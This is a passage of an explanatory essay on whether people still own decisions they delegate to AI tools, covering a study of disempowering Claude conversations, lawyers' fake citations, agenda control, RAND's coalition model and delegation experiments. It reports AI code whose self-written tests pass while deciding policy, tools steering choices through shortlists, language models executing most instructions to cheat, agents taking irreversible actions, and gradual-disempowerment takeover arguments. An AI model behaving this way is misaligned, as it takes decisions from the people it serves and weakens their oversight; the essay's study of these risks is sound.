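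Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle (9.5 per cent in the chart in Anthropic's summary), roughly 5 per cent of those about health, roughly 5 per cent of those about society and culture, and less than 1 per cent of those about software.

In conversations with a risk of action distortion, Claude most often wrote a complete script, usually for a message in a personal relationship. In one group of conversations, users asked Claude what to say before nearly every message to a romantic interest and sent its text with little or no change. Claude also told them when to send it, such as after three or four hours.

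Researchers grouped together about 50 cases in which users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many of these users regretted it. An AI summarised their reactions as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", phrases that are illustrative rather than exact quotations. If the summaries are accurate, these users did not recognise the messages they had sent as their own.

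But regret is an imperfect sign of this. Some of the messages led to rejection or a worse quarrel, and people may disown a message because it failed. Someone whose AI-drafted message won a partner back might never question whether it was their own. Users may also feel regret without returning to tell Claude, so Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, which is unsurprising because those signs often included regret. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. A user's approval is therefore poor evidence that a draft says what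 they would have wanted to say after thinking about it.

This could affect how companies train AI systems, because they often use a preference model, a program that predicts which answer people would like better. Sharma and colleagues tested one by having Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. The answers that the preference model scored highest were about as likely to be disempowering as the rest. The model therefore neither favoured disempowering answers, as the users' ratings might have led one to expect, nor penalised them.

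Sharma and colleagues regard deference as disempowering only when it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgments or actions that conflict with the person's values. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to give someone else authority over them, without necessarily being disempowered. Similarly, a shy man who asks Claude for help with every message to his sister may still be saying exactly what he wants to say.

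The classifier can't always distinguish him from someone who has stopped thinking. One group it rated as moderate asked for complete news articles for social media platforms, gave detailed instructions and accepted the results without changes. They may have wanted only articles that attract readers, in which case the drafts served their aims well.

The rates are also uncertain. The researchers checked the classifier against one person's ratings of 50 conversations. It gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is weak evidence of accuracy, since a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". Even a low error rate can distort the count of something rare. About 110,000 conversations passed the filter, and roughly 1,140 were rated severe for reality distortion. If the classifier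 had wrongly given that rating to just one in 200 of the 110,000, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. A check of 50 conversations can't rule this out. In a test, the filter also discarded about 12 per cent of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings, which would make the counts too low.

Sharma, who led the study, and McCain, who helped with the technical work, both worked at Anthropic, and Claude models did the rating. Anthropic has an interest in low figures, although the study also reports unflattering results, such as an apparent rise in risky conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The machine-learning conference ICML lists *Who's in Charge?* among its 2026 posters. The researchers have published their instructions to the classifier, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own users' conversations.

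### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers have long signed documents that somebody else drafted, and the courts have not accepted AI as a reason to check them less. In June 2025, the High Court in England dealt with two cases together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. In the first, a barrister acting for a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using generative AI, but the court thought that either her denial was untrue or she had included false citations deliberately. In the second, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI tools. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist.

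The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and that the same duty applies when they rely on someone else's AI research. It compared this to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. The solicitor therefore could not excuse himself by saying that he had not used the tool.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, sets out similar duties for lawyers in the United States. How much a lawyer has to check depends on the tool and the task. But lawyers may not leave work that calls for professional judgment, such as advising a client or negotiating a claim, to an AI tool alone. They may also have to consult the client if the tool's output will influence a significant decision in the case.

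A lawyer who has checked the citations in an AI draft still has to judge whether it asks for what the client wants. Suppose an AI tool drafts a claim for a homeless woman, and every case it cites is real. The draft asks the council for accommodation anywhere in the city, but the woman mainly wants to stay near her daughter's school. Checking the citations would not reveal this problem. To find it, the lawyer has to know what the client wants before reading the draft, rather than infer it from the draft.

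A lawyer can fully own an argument and still fail in her duty to the court. She may work out the argument, believe in it and tell an AI tool to put it into words, and the tool may add a case that doesn't exist. Courts have good reason to concentrate on invented cases, since the other side and the judge may waste time looking for them. But a lawyer whose citations are all real has shown only that she checks her drafts for one kind of mistake.

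### Developers and code that passes its tests

Software developers increasingly approve code that an AI tool has written. In February 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for an extreme version of this, in which he accepted every change without reading it. He had weekend projects in mind, where errors do less harm than they could in code that handles wages or medical records.

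Sharma and colleagues' study found a low rate of risky conversations about software, but that doesn't show that developers keep control of their code. The study filtered out purely technical conversations and rated help with technical tasks as "none" for action distortion, so a developer who approved a thousand lines of code without reading them might never have appeared in its figures.

Developers have one advantage over the manager with her announcement, because they can run a draft and see what happens. They usually also have automated tests, which check that the code gives the expected result in particular cases, but someone has to decide what that result should be. Suppose a developer at the retail chain asks an AI tool to move the loyalty points of Branch 7's customers to the next branch. The tool writes the code and the tests. The code cancels any points more than two years old, one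 of the tests checks that it does, and all the tests pass.

The code passes its tests, but it conflicts with what the company has told its customers, which is that their points never expire. The tool has decided a question of company policy, and because it also wrote the tests, they show only that the code matches the tool's interpretation of the request. A second developer who reviews the change might look for crashes and security holes, find none and approve it too.

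The first developer could have caught this without reading every line. Before asking for the code, she could have written down what it had to do, including that no customer should lose points, and turned that requirement into a test herself. The tool's code would have failed that test.

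## When AI chooses the options or the method

A manager can judge an AI tool's recommendation carefully, reject it for a good reason and still have little control over which branch closes. Suppose the tool narrows the twelve branches down to three and recommends closing Branch 7. She studies the accounts of all three, concludes that Branch 9 is weaker and closes it instead. She passes the disagreement test. But if she had looked at all twelve, she would have closed Branch 4, which the tool had already dropped from the list.

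Something similar can happen after she chooses. If she tells an AI agent to cut the wage bill at a branch and leaves the method to it, the agent may choose who loses their shifts.

### Choosing from a shortlist

Agenda control means influencing an outcome by determining which options the decider sees. If the tool shortlists three of the twelve branches in a way unrelated to what the manager wants, the list will omit her first choice 75 per cent of the time and all of her top three 38 per cent of the time. On average, the best branch on the list will be about third in her own ranking.

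A tool that knew her ranking could get her to close any of the twelve branches except the two she was least willing to close, without recommending anything. It would only have to list that branch with two that she would be even less willing to close. A helpful tool would use the same knowledge to make sure her first choice was on the list.

Shortlists are often necessary, and leaving a branch off one doesn't always reduce the manager's control. If she told the tool to drop every branch with more than five years left on its lease, and it dropped Branch 4 for that reason, the omission reflects her own judgment. If the tool dropped Branch 4 by a standard she has never heard of and wouldn't accept, she still owns her preference for Branch 9 over Branch 7, but she hasn't decided which of the company's branches should close.

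An AI can also narrow the options without listing them. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, the blogger benjosaur, who builds AI tools for government, gives the example of public consultations. Officials ask people what they think of a proposed policy, and an AI labels the main themes in thousands of replies. Choosing the most important themes takes judgment and loses information. Different labels might have given the officials a different picture of what the public wants and made other policies seem reasonable. The officials may therefore never think of some policies, even though they remain free to choose any of them.

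### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, try to make such losses of control measurable. Their model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if, whenever all its members agree, the group does what they want regardless of what everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

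Suppose three managers, A, B and C, decide by majority vote whether to close Branch 7. Head office then decides that a closure also needs the AI tool's approval. The last two rows of the table assume that the managers and the tool each have a 50% chance of favouring the closure, independently of each other.

| | Majority vote | Majority vote plus AI approval |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal coalitions that can close the branch | AB, AC, BC | AB + AI, AC + AI, BC + AI |
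| Minimal coalitions that can keep it open | AB, AC, BC | AB, AC, BC, or the AI alone |
| Members needed to close it | 2 | 3 |
| Chance that a given manager's vote makes the difference | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that the AI's answer makes the difference | None | 1/2 |

The tool can't close a branch by itself, but its veto can block a closure that all three managers support. Each manager's vote now decides the outcome half as often. A's vote used to be decisive whenever B and C disagreed, but now the tool must also approve.

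Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking three things: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. They also distinguish three routes by which AI can reduce human agency. In AI enfranchisement, an AI gains decision-making power, as with the veto, and this changes the make-up of the decisive coalitions. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part, as would happen if head office dropped manager C from the vote because the tool had made the work quicker. The third route is agenda control.

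These routes end in what Moon and Boudreaux call a terminal state, "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices." If head office let the tool alone decide which branches close and which stay open, the tool would be that coalition. But a group can reach this state without any AI. If head office drops C and requires a majority of the remaining two, A and B have to agree on everything, so together they are the only minimal coalition. Whether the number of coalitions is alarming therefore depends on who belongs to them.

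The mathematics also doesn't show that that state would be permanent. Head office could give the managers their votes back. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse the change: AIs would have to agree to give up control, people might have lost the skills to decide for themselves, and removing AI from many connected systems would be costly and complex. These claims about institutions and people need their own evidence. The first is far-fetched for a branch-ranking tool, but the second could come true in a company whose managers haven't assessed a branch themselves for ten years.

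Boudreaux's larger worry is that each step may make sense while thousands of them add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, it can weaken, without any sudden takeover, the means by which people influence the economy, culture and the state, including voting and consumer choice.

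### Influence without a vote

Counting coalitions shows who could determine an outcome, which may differ from who does. A tool that can veto closures but approves every one has a lot of formal power and almost no effect. But if A and B both copy the tool's recommendation without reading the accounts, they still count as an all-human coalition, although neither has judged the closure.

AI members can also influence a group without outvoting anyone. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people exchanged suggestions with partners who might be human or AI, and the groups tended to converge on a consensus led by the AI agents. People were less willing to adopt a suggestion if they thought it came from an AI, but more willing if it was close to what the group was already saying. The AI agents had much less influence when they used a less capable model whose output was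 inconsistent from one round to the next. People may therefore have been influenced by AI positions that seemed to be the group's view.

An AI that controls the agenda can determine the result of a vote even if it doesn't vote. Suppose the three managers rank the branches they would close as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Branch 7 | Branch 9 | Branch 4 |
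| Manager B | Branch 9 | Branch 4 | Branch 7 |
| Manager C | Branch 4 | Branch 7 | Branch 9 |

Among the three managers, a majority would rather close Branch 7 than Branch 9, a majority would rather close 9 than 4, and a majority would rather close 4 than 7. The tool asks them to compare two branches, then compare the winner with the third. If it starts with 7 and 9, they close Branch 4. If it starts with 9 and 4, they close Branch 7, and if it starts with 4 and 7, they close Branch 9. All three managers vote as they think best, and the minimal coalitions are still AB, AC and BC, but the tool has picked the branch by choosing which pair they saw first.

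Preferences don't often form such a cycle, and managers who noticed one could refuse to vote in pairs. Excluded options are harder to notice. Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" because people don't know which options an AI has left out. To measure this control, a company would need a record of the excluded options and some idea of what its managers would have chosen if they had seen them.

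Boudreaux suggests looking for signs of erosion by tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. These figures are easier to collect, although a low override rate is as ambiguous here as it was for the Spanish police. In June 2026, he said that RAND was still developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new AI model affects human decision-making. Nobody yet knows how far along any of the three routes real organisations are, or where the point of no return would be.

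Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that policy-makers consider requiring a minimum number of humans in decisive coalitions for high-stakes fields such as military applications and critical infrastructure. In the veto example, a minimum of two would be met because every coalition that can close Branch 7 includes two managers, yet the managers can no longer close it by themselves. A stricter rule would require that some group made up only of people be able to settle the matter either way.

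### Setting a goal and leaving the method open

One danger of letting AI choose the method is that people may like not knowing what it is. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a task psychologists often use to measure cheating. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent per point. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so reporting honestly earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

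The first study randomly assigned 597 people to report die rolls themselves or to have a simple machine do it. Those who used the machine gave it instructions in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for what to report for each number rolled. Others trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes. The rest turned a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In the second study, with 801 people, those offered the machine could choose to report the rolls themselves.

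| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote rules for the machine | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the machine | About 50% |
| Set a goal for the machine | 12–16% |

The figure of 84 to 88 per cent is a generous count of cheats, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. Someone who moved it a single notch away from accuracy counted as a partial cheat. If people had turned the dial at random, 1 in 7, or 14 per cent, would have landed on the honest setting, which is about the share that did. Some participants may have seen the middle of the dial as a sensible compromise rather than as a request to lie. The drop in honesty is probably real, though, because the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of these categories, and when they changed the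 labels on the dial.

The second study's figures for the machine come only from the participants who chose to use it, about half of the total, and they might have been less honest to begin with. This can't explain the first study's results, which were very similar even though participants couldn't choose whether to use the machine.

Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. A dial lets people benefit from false reports without specifying one, while people who write a rule such as "if the die shows one, report six" have to specify the false report themselves. But deniability can't be the whole explanation, because about a quarter of the rule-writers still asked for false reports, compared with 5 per cent of those who reported for themselves. The researchers hadn't expected this. Perhaps it is easier to write a false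 rule once than to enter false numbers repeatedly.

These participants could disown a choice they had in effect made, whereas much of the worry about delegation concerns people who claim decisions they haven't really made. In a separate check, the most common prediction of how each set of examples would make the machine behave was correct. A person who picks the set with all sixes therefore has a good idea what the machine will report. Because the result serves her aim and she could have chosen otherwise, the decision to inflate the rolls is just as much hers even though the machine filled in the numbers.

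Ownership is harder to judge when a manager can't predict the AI's method. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* applies the experiment to managers who tell an AI agent to fill vacancies faster. The agent could advertise the jobs sooner, or it could reject every applicant who has to give three months' notice. If the manager would have refused to write that down as a rule and had no reason to expect it, the method isn't her decision, although she will have to answer for it. If she suspected something of the kind and preferred not to ask, she is much closer to the people in the experiment who turned the dial.

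People can safely leave the method open when they would accept any method the agent is likely to use. A manager who asks an agent to book a van for moving the stock, for example, doesn't need to choose the hire company. But when the task involves vacancies or wages, some of the likely methods break promises or the law. Köbis and colleagues mention ride-sharing algorithms, tasked with maximising profit, that prompted drivers to move elsewhere to create artificial shortages and raise fares.

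### Agents that don't object

A human agent can return a decision to the person who delegated it by refusing to carry it out. In later studies by Köbis and colleagues, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or a language model. They did this first for the die task and then for a task in which they could under-report their earnings to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing lost them money. The models carried out about 95 per cent of them in the die task and about 60 per cent in the tax task.

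The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these rates may not hold today. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions reduced them most. But the difference between people and AI agents matters for ownership whatever the current rates are. An employee who says "I'm not going to drop applicants for having a notice period" forces the manager to decide whether she wants them dropped, but if an agent simply drops them, she may never consider the question.

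When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, however, about 25 per cent said they had asked for some cheating, while independent raters put the figure at 40 per cent. In the die task, there was no evidence that people asked machines for more cheating than they asked of humans, and in the tax task the difference was small. Most prompts to a chatbot may therefore be more like the rules than the dial, unless they state only a goal.

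Delegation to machines can also improve people's behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports an experiment in which people who delegated to artificial agents behaved more cooperatively in a game where everyone risks losing money if the group contributes too little. The same paper cites earlier work in which people delegating to other humans tended to pick the agents who would donate least, so people can also avoid an unpleasant choice without using AI.

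### Clearing the queue

A person may also give an instruction that suits how she feels at that moment but conflicts with what she generally wants. Michael Schrage, a lecturer at MIT Sloan, imagines such a case in his white paper *Whose Ally is 'Your' Agent*, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. A finance chief is preparing to present her company's results, and part of her wants to challenge assumptions and keep options open. But at midnight she is exhausted, has seventeen open decisions and wants to go home, so she tells her AI agent to "clear the queue".

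The instruction is hers, but it gives almost no guidance on the seventeen decisions. If each is a yes or no, there are 2¹⁷, or 131,072, ways to answer them all, and every one empties the queue. The agent could approve or reject everything. It could also study her past decisions and try to answer as she would, which would be more helpful, but it might repeat assumptions she had meant to question before the presentation.

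Schrage builds on a 1978 paper by the economist Thomas Schelling, which treats people as having competing interests they have to manage. An AI agent usually serves whichever interest prevailed when the person typed the prompt. By Frankfurt's standard, the finance chief is in the same position as the manager who signs at ten to five because she wants to go home. But Schrage doesn't think the tired self is always the irrational one. Speed and deliberation can both be legitimate aims, and some of the seventeen decisions may already have been delayed too long.

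His argument is theoretical, and he offers no data on how often people give such instructions. But the case shows that one instruction can be enough for some decisions and not for others. If four of the seventeen are routine refunds, and she has always approved refunds under £50, then by saying "clear the queue" she is asking the agent to apply a policy she already has. If another is whether to close Branch 7, she has delegated the aim, the standards and the choice. She might reopen that decision in the morning, unless the agent has already given notice on the lease.

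### Which authority people want to keep

When asked in advance, many people want an AI to do much of the work but not to make the final decision. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each person considered nine imaginary tasks from a set of 45, one from each of nine areas of life, such as travel or personal finance, and said how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

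People wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15.0 per cent of the answers and none of it in 16.0 per cent. They were most willing to delegate travel and communication and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support. For communication, they wanted the AI to do the entire task in 25.3 per cent of the answers.

Wheeler and colleagues argue that a single scale from "human" to "automatic" hides several separate choices. They distinguish execution (how much of the work the AI does), collaboration (how involved the person stays), leadership (how far the AI directs the activity) and authority (whether a person can approve, review or override what matters). Their results partly support this. After accounting for other factors, they found that people who thought a task needed more collaboration did not want the AI to do less of it, but people who wanted the AI to take the lead also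 tended to want it to do more.

The survey also asked people who wanted at least some AI involvement how the AI should do the task. One person wanted it to find suitable times for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment." Wheeler and colleagues call this preference bounded autonomy. But only 8.8 per cent of the 2,156 usable answers explicitly kept review, approval, choice or the final say for the person. The question didn't ask about this, so many people may have taken their final say for granted, or they may not have thought about it.

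The participants were mostly people who knew AI well, and 62 per cent had a positive view of it. They were also imagining the tasks, so they might set different limits after an agent had booked the wrong flight. Even if their stated preferences are accurate, approval gives people less control than it seems to, because they don't see the options the AI ruled out. This hardly matters for a dentist's appointment, but someone who asks an AI to find a care home for her father, and approves the one it proposes, may be approving a decision the AI has largely made.

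### When "the real decision" keeps moving

People who want to automate one more step can always say that the real decision comes later, because they use "the real decision" to mean whatever is left for humans to decide. benjosaur gives the example of a birthday message. People first let a calendar remember the birthday, saying that the real decision is what to write. Once an app writes the message, they say that the real decision is whether to send it. Once an AI also sends it, they say that no real decisions happen on social media anyway.

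This is a serious objection to any rule that only requires a human to make the final decision. As benjosaur points out, earlier decisions determine how much is left to decide at the end. A company could follow such a rule for years while reducing the manager's role from comparing twelve branches to comparing three, and then to approving one.

The objection is weaker against an account that doesn't single out one real decision. The goal, options, standards, choice, execution and revision are all parts of the decision about Branch 7, and choosing carefully doesn't give the manager back control of the options. She can let the tool draw up the shortlist if she set the standards for it and would notice if the tool stopped following them. If she has lost control of the standards, calling her signature the real decision doesn't make up for that.

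benjosaur suggests that automating a step may leave human agency intact when the step involves no judgment about what matters, such as forwarding a certain report to a certain address. There is only one correct way to do it. Summarising is different, because several summaries can be accurate and each can lead the reader to a different conclusion. By this standard, someone can let the tool add up the rent for twelve branches without much thought, but asking it to "summarise the main problems at each branch" hands over part of the judgment.

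A changed outcome doesn't prove that anyone has lost control, as benjosaur also notes, because two people doing the same work by hand would often reach different conclusions. Testing for a loss of control requires comparing the range of decisions people reach with the tool to the range they reach without it. If ten managers without the tool would have closed five different branches between them, and ten managers using the same shortlist all close Branch 9, the tool has probably narrowed their choices. It may have done so by giving them better information, so someone would still have to check why the other branches dropped out.

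People are most likely to miss the moving boundary when they compare each arrangement only with the one before it. Suppose the tool ranks the branches in the first year, removes nine from consideration in the second and proposes the standards for ranking them in the third. Each change is small, and the manager approves every closure throughout. But in the first year she could have explained why the other eleven branches should stay open, and by the third she may be able to explain only why she agreed to close the one she did.

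## Keeping the decision with the person

The simplest way for a manager to keep the decision about whether to close Branch 7 her own is to form a view before she opens the AI tool's report. She might write, "Close Branch 7, because the rent doubles in June. I'd reconsider if the landlord offered a lower rent, or if most of the staff couldn't transfer." She can then see where the report differs from her view, and use her reasons for reconsidering to tell a good objection from one that is only confidently worded. Writing the note takes a few minutes, but she has to study the accounts first, which may be the work she hoped to avoid by using the tool.

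### Answering first

People who record their own answer before seeing an AI's are less influenced by it, whether or not it is right. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 kinds of finding in animal X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, and eight recorded their own diagnosis before seeing them. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported it 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who made their own diagnosis first.

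On the findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who answered first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66 per cent against 62) and less accurate when it was right (94 per cent against 96). Overall, the two groups did about equally well, and answering first took no detectable extra time. Because there were so few radiologists, these differences are more reliable evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

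The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, including about 5 per cent of those on which they and the AI disagreed, although the AI was more accurate. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports the same drawback in other studies, where experts who answered first made less use of AI advice even when the AI was more accurate. The manager should therefore also write down what would change her mind. The radiologists recorded only a diagnosis, so the experiment doesn't show whether this works.

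Answering before using the AI may also help people think of more ideas themselves. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people wrote essays based on a set of documents. When they had enough time, those who got access to a language model only after working alone best matched the performance of people who had no access. Those who had access early did worse, though this was only a trend. They also developed fewer distinct arguments, even when they had used the model just to navigate the documents.

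A trial with physicians gives some reason to let people use the AI from the start instead of answering first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. The 43 who answered first scored 75 per cent before consulting the AI and 82 per cent afterwards. The 27 who had the AI from the start scored 85 per cent. That three-point gap could be due to chance, but the group that started with the AI did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. The AI alone scored 87 per cent, so physicians who kept more of their own answers probably kept some that were worse than the AI's.

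But the physicians who answered first also had to paste their answers into the AI. The system was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view, but apparently it didn't. Everett and colleagues later compared a sample of 58 cases. The AI's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48 per cent of cases when it had seen them, and in 3 per cent when it had not. Much of the AI's second opinion may therefore have repeated the physician's. The physicians might have learned more from the AI if they had written down their answers without showing them to it. The manager can do this with Branch 7 by writing down her choice and leaving it out of the prompt.

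### Asking for the case against

Once the manager has the tool's recommendation, she can ask for the strongest case against closing Branch 7. Even a tool that tends to agree with her will then give objections. But it will also produce a case against closing any other branch, so she learns nothing from the fact that it produced one. She should also ask for the case against closing Branch 9, and look in both for facts she can check, such as the date on a lease.

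The evidence for this remedy is indirect. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI criticised both the physician's reasoning and its own. After seeing the criticism, physicians who had answered first improved their diagnosis or next steps in 36 per cent of cases and made them worse in 8 per cent. The trial had no group that answered first and then saw the AI's answer without the criticism, so the answer alone might have had the same effect. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people became better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about a model's answer. Asking the manager "What would have to be true for closing Branch 7 to be a mistake?" might therefore help her more than a page of objections, because the question leaves some of the thinking to her.

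### Skill and the ability to disagree

A manager can usefully disagree with the tool only if she can still assess a branch herself. Suppose she assesses 70 per cent of branches correctly, the tool gets 65 per cent right, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, she should keep her own answer. If she then relies on the tool for two years and her accuracy falls to 60 per cent, she should follow the tool, which gives her even less practice. Deferring is reasonable given the skill she has left, but she is poorly placed to notice if the tool gets worse.

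Expertise seems to offer some protection against bad AI advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public answered questions about tutoring, some of which came with wrong suggestions from an AI. When the AI was wrong and showed only its answer, tutors answered 66 per cent of the questions incorrectly, compared with 75.5 per cent for the public. The two groups did not differ significantly without suggestions, so the tutors' modest advantage seems to have come from resisting the wrong ones.

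The best-known evidence that people lose skill by using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

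The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. But nobody assigned endoscopists at random to work with or without the system for three months, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the drop. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. He also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not detectably fall.

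A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). The table gives the percentage of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
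|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first period to the last in either group. The inexperienced endoscopists were still learning, which could have hidden a loss. The results for the experienced ones are compatible with a small decline. A decline as large as the one in the Polish study looks unlikely, although the two studies counted different things.

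The studies also differed in timing, since the Polish endoscopists were measured while they still used AI on some days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may be temporary. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was helping. Someone used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen might keep looking around less for a while after the AI is gone.

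A temporary loss would still matter to the manager, because the tool will make its mistakes while she is using it. But she would need a different remedy. If her skill is intact and only her attention has slipped, an occasional branch review without the tool might be enough to restore her attention. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing, and Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their own work hypothesis-generating in their published reply to letters about the study.

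In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who hand part of a task to a reliable tool may simply shift their attention elsewhere, such as to examining the whole bowel lining. They see this as harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate checks on how well doctors perform with and without it.

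When the tool is good, working without it for practice leads to worse results. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, a hospital that switched the AI off for one colonoscopy in ten would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients per thousand. Practising on simulated cases would avoid this. The manager can practise more easily, because she can assess two of the twelve branches alone and then run the tool on them as well, which takes only some extra time.

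### Recording disagreements and protecting the people who disagree

Companies often record what someone decided but not that they disagreed with an AI. Kaan Esendemir, an enterprise architect quoted in a People Managing People article, calls an override "feedback that can help improve the system". The article suggests that a company pick three kinds of important decision, count the overrides recorded over six months and review what happened after each one.

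Suppose a manager planned to close Branch 7, read that the tool recommended Branch 9, and closed Branch 9. A log of overrides would omit her disagreement because her final decision matched the recommendation. The log therefore has to start with the choice she wrote down before seeing the recommendation. It can then include every disagreement, whether or not she changed her decision, with her reason each time. For decisions whose results become known, such as stock orders, the company could eventually calculate how often she switches when the tool is right and when it is wrong.

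Judging from a log whether a manager is right to override the tool can take longer than a company might expect. If she overrides it on twelve stock orders and is right on eight, that could easily be luck. With an even chance of being right each time, she would do at least that well about one time in five. For branch closures, which are rare and have no known right answer, the log is useful mainly for the reasons she records. If five entries all read "I know this area", they would be worth asking her about.

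People will keep an honest log only if it can't hurt them. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, says a doctor might see agreeing with the AI as less risky than having to defend overruling it after a mistake. The Polish job centre advisers had similar fears. A company can reduce this imbalance by asking for a reason whether or not the person follows the tool, and by judging decisions on what the person could have known at the time.

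Protecting people who override the tool also protects bad overrides, unless someone reads their reasons. A policy that welcomes disagreement shouldn't protect a manager who keeps Branch 7 open because her cousin works there. The Polish case is also better evidence that fear suppresses overrides than it is that protection would lead to good ones.

### Slowing down the decisions that are hard to undo

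According to People Managing People, the management writer Jurgen Appelo objects that people become bottlenecks when they have to approve more of what AI does. He calls this the humans-in-the-loop trap, in which the whole operation can move only as fast as its slowest person. Constant approval requests also wear down people's attention. If a manager has to approve 200 of an AI agent's actions a day, and each deserves two minutes, she needs six hours and forty minutes. If she gives each one five seconds, she finishes in about 17 minutes but has barely evaluated any of them.

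It makes more sense to match scrutiny to how hard an action is to undo. Amazon calls decisions that are hard to reverse one-way doors and the others two-way doors, and Tomašev and colleagues apply this distinction to AI agents. They want stricter limits on an agent's authority to take irreversible actions, such as sending an email, deleting a database or making a trade, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. If only five of the manager's 200 actions are irreversible, she can spend twenty minutes on each of those and finish in an hour and forty minutes. She might let the agent prepare the notice on Branch 7's lease but never let it send one.

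However, reversible steps can add up to something irreversible. An agent might order slightly less stock for Branch 7 every week. The manager could undo any one of these orders, but after six months customers have gone elsewhere and closing the branch looks justified. Someone therefore has to review the accumulated effect at fixed intervals. Tomašev and colleagues also ask how many agents one person can oversee before tiredness leads to mistakes. They haven't tested their proposal.

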